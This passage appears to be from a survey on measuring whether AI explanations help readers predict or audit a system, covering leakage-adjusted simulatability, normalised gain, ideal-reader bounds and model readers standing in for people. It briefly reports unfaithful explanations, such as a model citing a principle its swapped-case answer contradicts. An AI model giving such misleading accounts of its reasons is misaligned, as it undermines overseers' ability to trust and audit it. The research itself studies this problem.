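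The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of grader. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined explanations of why a system denied a request when it had several reasons to do so. Suppose a lender refuses an application because the repayment is too high and a document is missing. An explanation that mentions only the repayment gives a true reason, but an applicant who borrows less will still be refused.

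Three language models rated such explanations from 1 to 5. The researchers could compute exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed. They measured how well the ratings separated explanations that passed this check from those that failed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the scores were 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. When they were asked whether the stated reasons were true, they approved nearly every explanation, and their ratings separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones little better than guessing (0.54 to 0.56).

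An auditor may therefore learn very little by asking a language model whether an explanation is correct, but asking it what would happen next can be informative. The three models still differed widely on the second question, and only the exact check showed which were reliable.

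## Language models as stand-in readers, and calculations of the most an explanation could help

Researchers often use a language model in place of human readers because tests with people are slow and expensive. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) needed 1,800 human responses to cover less than 1% of its data. A model also retains nothing from an item after answering, so researchers can test it on the same item with and without the explanation, and practice can't account for the difference.

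Some researchers prompt an existing model to act as the reader, and others train one for the purpose. Sun trains a separate reader for each kind of explanation and compares its accuracy with that of a reader trained without explanations. Both approaches assume that text which helps a model reader would also help a person, and leakage can distort their results.

### Separating leakage from information

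In one question that Hase and colleagues used, a model had to choose whether marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. It chose exhaustion and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader can identify the option the model chose from this explanation without seeing the question, so the explanation leaks the output.

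Leakage is not a fault in itself, because a good reason usually points to its conclusion. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They therefore kept the leaking explanations but scored them separately:

1. They trained a small T5 model to predict another model's outputs. They sometimes hid the input and sometimes the explanation, so that the reader learned to use both.
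2. For each test item, the reader predicted the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.
3. If the reader was right from the explanation alone, the item went into the leaking group. Otherwise it went into the non-leaking group.
4. In each group, they subtracted the reader's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
5. They averaged the two gains, giving each group equal weight whatever its size.

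leakage-adjusted score = (gain in leaking group + gain in non-leaking group) ÷ 2

The table shows an invented example with 100 items.

| Group | Items | Right from input alone | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 52 | 76 | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 8 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 62 | 84 | +22 points |

The ordinary gain is 22 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10) ÷ 2 = 10 points. The explanations helped mainly where they gave the output away and did slight harm elsewhere.

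Equal weighting stops the leaking group from dominating the score, but it lets a few items greatly influence it. In the example, one more correct prediction in the non-leaking group would raise the adjusted score by 2.5 points. When 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score.

The non-leaking group also mixes explanations that don't reveal the output with explanations that suggest the wrong one. For example, one person explained why people buy more products during an economic boom with the words "being able to use", which was the text of a different option. The explanation misled the model reader and counted as non-leaking. A negative gain in this group may therefore reflect bad explanations as well as the absence of leakage.

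The score still showed differences that similarity to human-written explanations did not. Hase and colleagues compared two versions of a T5 model on the sentence task. One wrote explanations from the input alone, and the other wrote them to fit its answer. Their similarity scores were almost the same (19.5 and 19.4), but their adjusted scores were −15.8 and +4.3, respectively. Human-written explanations also had an adjusted score of +4.3.

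### Readers that already know the answer

Current language models can often do the task of the model being explained, which makes it hard to tell whether they use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that matches biographies to professions. The classifiers were wrong on half the test items, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 50%.

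On several datasets, readers given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%. They must have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions little, whether the explanations were influential words, summaries of internal concepts or free-text reasons.

Either the explanations contained little of use or the readers ignored them. One comparison suggests that the readers ignored them. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method gave words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as signs of a dentist. Another gave only words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", as signs that the person was not a dentist. The reader scored an average of 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

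An earlier study tried to force readers to use the explanations by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations that leak the hidden names. They invented an "explanation" that only gave the name of the class, and it beat every real method although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including an explanation like this as a baseline, testing more items that the classifier gets wrong, and using several readers.

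### The share of errors that an explanation removes

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that explanations from recent language models clearly improve predictions of those models' answers. Mayne and colleagues turned records about patients, employees, bank customers and others into yes/no questions, and added moral dilemmas with two options. A model answered a question and explained its answer. The researchers then selected a similar case, usually a real record that differed in at most two facts, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Five other language models predicted the first model's answer to the new case, with and without the explanation. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases.

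An explanation can't add many points if readers already predict well without it, so Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Dividing the gain in accuracy by the reader's error rate without the explanation gives the share of errors that the explanation removes. For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the readers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. The readers' error rate without explanations was 28.8%, and the explanations removed about 10.3 points of it, or 35.6% of the errors.

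The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Very small models had the lowest gains, but beyond a modest size the gains showed no clear trend with size. GPT-5.2 reached 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 28.4%. By the same formula, the explanations in Hong and Roth's experiment with student volunteers removed only about 5% of people's errors.

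Even a perfect explanation could not bring the gain to 100%, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A reader that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a little under half of that maximum.

The gain also depends on the reader. Averaged over the models being explained, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% without explanations to 76.9% with them, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. Dividing each gain by the reader's error rate without explanations gives normalised gains of 34% and 23%, so the readers still differ. They broadly agreed, however, on which models' explanations helped most.

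#### Explanations that misled every reader

Mayne and colleagues published rates for ten models. All five readers predicted wrongly after 5.8% to 15.1% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, going straight ahead would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

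Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading. Their count includes cases that readers would have got wrong anyway, so it probably overstates how often the explanations caused the error. But on moral dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B did increase readers' errors overall, by about 30%. The average normalised gain on those dilemmas was only 6.0%.

#### Explanations from another model

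Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model by replacing them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better in all five model families, with normalised gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for explanations from other models. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

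In the same figures, about nine tenths of the gain did not depend on whose explanation it was. This may be partly because readers expected too much change. When a model's answer stayed the same, readers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation, depending on the reader, and in 12% to 20% with one. Any text that defends the original answer might persuade a reader to expect it again. An empty explanation would have been a useful control for this.

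### Evidence from the passage or the model's own reasons

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared two sources of explanation for models' answers about Wikipedia passages. The first was a program that altered parts of the passage to estimate which sentences and words had most influenced the answer. The researchers put these into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o mini rewrite them fluently. The second source was the models themselves, which explained their own answers. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

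| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential sentence and word, quoted | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Model's reasoning text | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

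For Llama, quoting the most influential sentence from the passage raised accuracy by 16.9 points, while quoting a random one raised it by only 4.5. We would expect this gap if the program found evidence that the model used.

However, the prompts that Hong and Roth published did not show GPT-5 mini the passage. It saw the two questions and the model's first answer, so a sentence quoted from the passage also gave it some of the text that the model had read. This could explain much of the gain, and why one model's reasoning text also helped GPT-5 mini predict other models. A reader that had the passage might gain far less.

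Changing the reader also changed the results. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, Llama's reasoning text still raised accuracy by 17.9 points, but the quoted sentence raised it by only 3.9. Given the quoted sentence, the two readers made the same prediction for only 29% of the questions. The advantage of reasoning text remained, but the advantage of quoted evidence over post-hoc explanations shrank to about 2 points.

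### Five tasks with an energy forecast

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave their readers much more information to begin with. The system was a statistical model that forecast one French household's weekly electricity use from nine facts: consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. A standard method called SHAP divided each forecast into contributions from these facts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the figures into short texts and then served as the readers. In an earlier study by the group, texts from these two models had average quality scores of 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5.

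In the main comparisons, the readers had the nine facts, the forecast and the SHAP figures, and usually the forecaster's typical error. The researchers varied only whether the readers also had the text. Readers made 2,730 judgments across the five tasks, including some in conditions not shown in the table.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
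| The same task, with mismatched text as a control | 45.0% | 47.9% (mismatched: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast moves when three facts change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the size of an error after five worked examples, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Decide whether a forecast is reliable: normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Decide whether a forecast is reliable: corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

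The texts did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, but there were only 60 test weeks, and the margins of error are wide enough that the texts could still have produced sizeable gains. The results were also unstable. In the first two rows, the readers apparently had the same task and the same information, yet accuracy with the real text was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the texts raised confidence merely by being there. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.81 without text, 3.90 with mismatched text and 3.95 with the real text. The presence of text therefore accounts for 0.09 of the increase and its content for 0.05. These changes are small, and the increase with mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result is compatible with the conclusion but doesn't establish it.

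The text had a much clearer effect when the data were corrupted. The researchers lowered the previous weeks' consumption in cold seasons and raised it in warm ones, then ran the forecaster again. Readers recognized the resulting forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without the text and only 15% of the time with it. They also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts when they had the text. The gap between their acceptance rates for reliable and unreliable forecasts fell from 25 percentage points to about 13.

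The texts described the forecaster's figures as if nothing were wrong. They could accurately report that low consumption in recent weeks had lowered a winter forecast, but this made an implausible input look like an ordinary reason. An explanation can thus be connected to the decision and still make a reader worse at checking it. No group of readers saw mismatched text with the corrupted data, so the harm might have come partly from the presence of a fluent text.

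### Why the results differ

The gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are consistent with the lack of clear gains in the energy study. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of language models, and without the explanation their readers had no direct evidence of which facts mattered to the model. In the energy study, readers already had that evidence from the SHAP figures, and the text repeated it.

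The tasks also differed. Most of the energy tasks were about whether the forecast was accurate, which depends on the household's actual energy use. Only the task with three changed facts tested predictions of the system's output, as Mayne and colleagues did. On that task, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 57.9%, a normalised gain of about 10%. This is close to the bottom of the range Mayne and colleagues found, but the energy study was too small to distinguish the gain from zero.

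### What an ideal reader could gain

If a text only repeats what the reader already has, there is a limit to how much it can help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, calculate that limit with an ideal reader who knows how often every combination of information and outcome occurs. The reader always chooses the action with the best expected score. If V is the information, s the truth, a the action and u(a, s) the score, the ideal reader's average score is:

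R(V) = average over V of [the largest expected value of u(a, s), given V, that any action a can achieve]

value of an explanation = R(other information and explanation) − R(other information)

Suppose a lender has approved 100 loans, 70 of which comply with its policy. An ideal reader with no information about individual loans would accept every approval and be right 70 times. Now suppose the explanations for 60 of the loans cite the applicant's income, and 54 of those 60 loans comply. Of the other 40 loans, 16 comply and 24 do not. An ideal reader who sees only the explanations would accept the 60 and reject the 40, and so be right 54 + 24 = 78 times, 8 more than without them.

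If the reader also has the applications, the explanations add nothing. The policy allows a repayment of up to a third of income, and each application states both the repayment and the income, so the ideal reader is right 100 times with or without the explanations.

Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any explanation that a fixed procedure computes from the input and output. Call the input x, the output y and the explanation z = E(x, y). A reader who has x and y can work out z, so any strategy that uses z is also available without it. The explanation can't lower the best score either, because the reader can ignore it. Therefore:

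R(x, y, z) = R(x, y)

The proof doesn't apply if the text contains information from elsewhere, such as a source the reader hasn't seen, or if the reader lacks part of the input, as GPT-5 mini lacked the passages in Hong and Roth's comparison. In the energy study, the readers had everything from which the texts were computed, so the texts could only save them work. A language model may need little help to read nine numbers.

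People need help using information they already have. A drawing of a maze already contains the route, so an ideal reader gains nothing when a system marks it, but a person is spared the search. Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation could help an imperfect reader. The reader may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the truth than how the whole input does. The explanation may also help the reader judge whether the output is right, by comparing the stated reasons with their own knowledge. A reader who knows nothing about how the inputs or outputs relate to the truth can't benefit in either way, unless the explanation directly states how likely the output is to be right.

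The ideal reader is also a poor model of an auditor. When the task is to predict the lender's decisions, this reader already knows how the lender's model behaves, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. The proof is therefore compatible with the gains Mayne and colleagues measured.

### Two human experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues use the ideal reader to check whether an experiment gave explanations a chance to help. They calculate the score an ideal reader could reach from the full input, then the score it could reach from people's unaided decisions alone. The difference is the room for improvement. They then give the ideal reader the explanation along with people's decisions, to see how much of that improvement the explanation could provide by itself.

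They applied this to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. People's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the useful information, and the explanations could have supplied roughly 26% to 39% of the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 points when people saw the influential words highlighted and by 8 points when they saw similar reviews.

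However, random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), although an ideal reader who has the review can learn nothing from them. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted, but the reanalysis doesn't show what.

In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. For the book reviews, one kind of explanation contained about half of the useful information on its own. But it added almost nothing to people's own decisions, because they could already tell what a reviewer thought. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue, plausibly, that their calculation would have predicted this disappointing result, but they made it after the results were known.

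The limits are also less firm than the proof makes them appear. Almost every review is unique, so Guo and colleagues could not count how often a particular text accompanies each outcome, and instead sorted the reviews into groups and counted within those. Sorting discards information that people in the original experiments had, because they read the full reviews, so they could in principle exceed the calculated limit. The explanations in both experiments were highlights or examples, and the method has not yet been tested in the same way with free-text reasons.

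A third application used Qwen3-14B in place of people to decide whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. Qwen3-14B was given the model's output and short descriptions of the model's most active internal features. An ideal reader's score stopped improving after three features. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by only 4 points even with five features, so the descriptions contained much more useful information than it extracted.

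### How well model readers match people

A model reader doesn't need to score the same as people if the aim is only to find the better of two explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which the order will be right. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with the two explanations, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the amounts by which the model reader's scores differ from them. The order is safe if:

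|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

In one experiment, people learned to estimate blood alcohol levels. They scored 63.6% after explanations of what would have changed the result, and 61.4% after explanations of its causes. If a model reader scored 20 points higher than people with the first kind and 21 points higher with the second, its scores would still rank the two kinds in the same order as people's scores. If it scored 20 and 23 points higher, the order would be reversed. Small differences between explanations are therefore the hardest to detect with model readers.

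Kenny and colleagues repeated five human experiments with 14 language models. In one of those experiments, 70 healthcare professionals had used three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier's training data. Twelve of the 14 models ranked the three kinds in an order that correlated positively with the human order, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five. With three items, half of all possible orders correlate positively, so a positive correlation is weak evidence of agreement. The analysis also ignored the margins of error in the human results. Agreement was stronger in an experiment on film recommendations, where GPT-5's average ratings of six kinds of explanation correlated at 0.90 with people's.

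Model readers are less reliable for measuring the size of an effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) replaced people with language models in a study of how credibility labels from an AI change judgements of political headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations also helped model readers far more than they helped people.

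Agreement on individual explanations is weaker still. Hase and colleagues acted as readers themselves for 600 items and compared their results with the T5 reader's. They agreed with it 78% of the time on whether an explanation leaked the output, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The correlation was only 0.29 for whether the explanation helped, made no difference or misled.

| Effect on the model reader | Items | Same effect on people |
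|---|---|---|
| Helped | 159 | 50 (31%) |
| No difference | 356 | 278 (78%) |
| Misled | 85 | 23 (27%) |

When an explanation changed the T5 reader's result, it usually made no difference to people, either because they could already predict the output from the input or because the text that confused T5 did not confuse them. The human readers were Hase and colleagues themselves, experts who knew the purpose of the test, so ordinary readers might agree with T5 even less. Newer model readers are far more capable than T5, but in Hong and Roth's study, model and human readers agreed on only about 60% of yes/no predictions.

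Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent texts would mislead people more than they misled GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but have not repeated the energy tasks with human readers.
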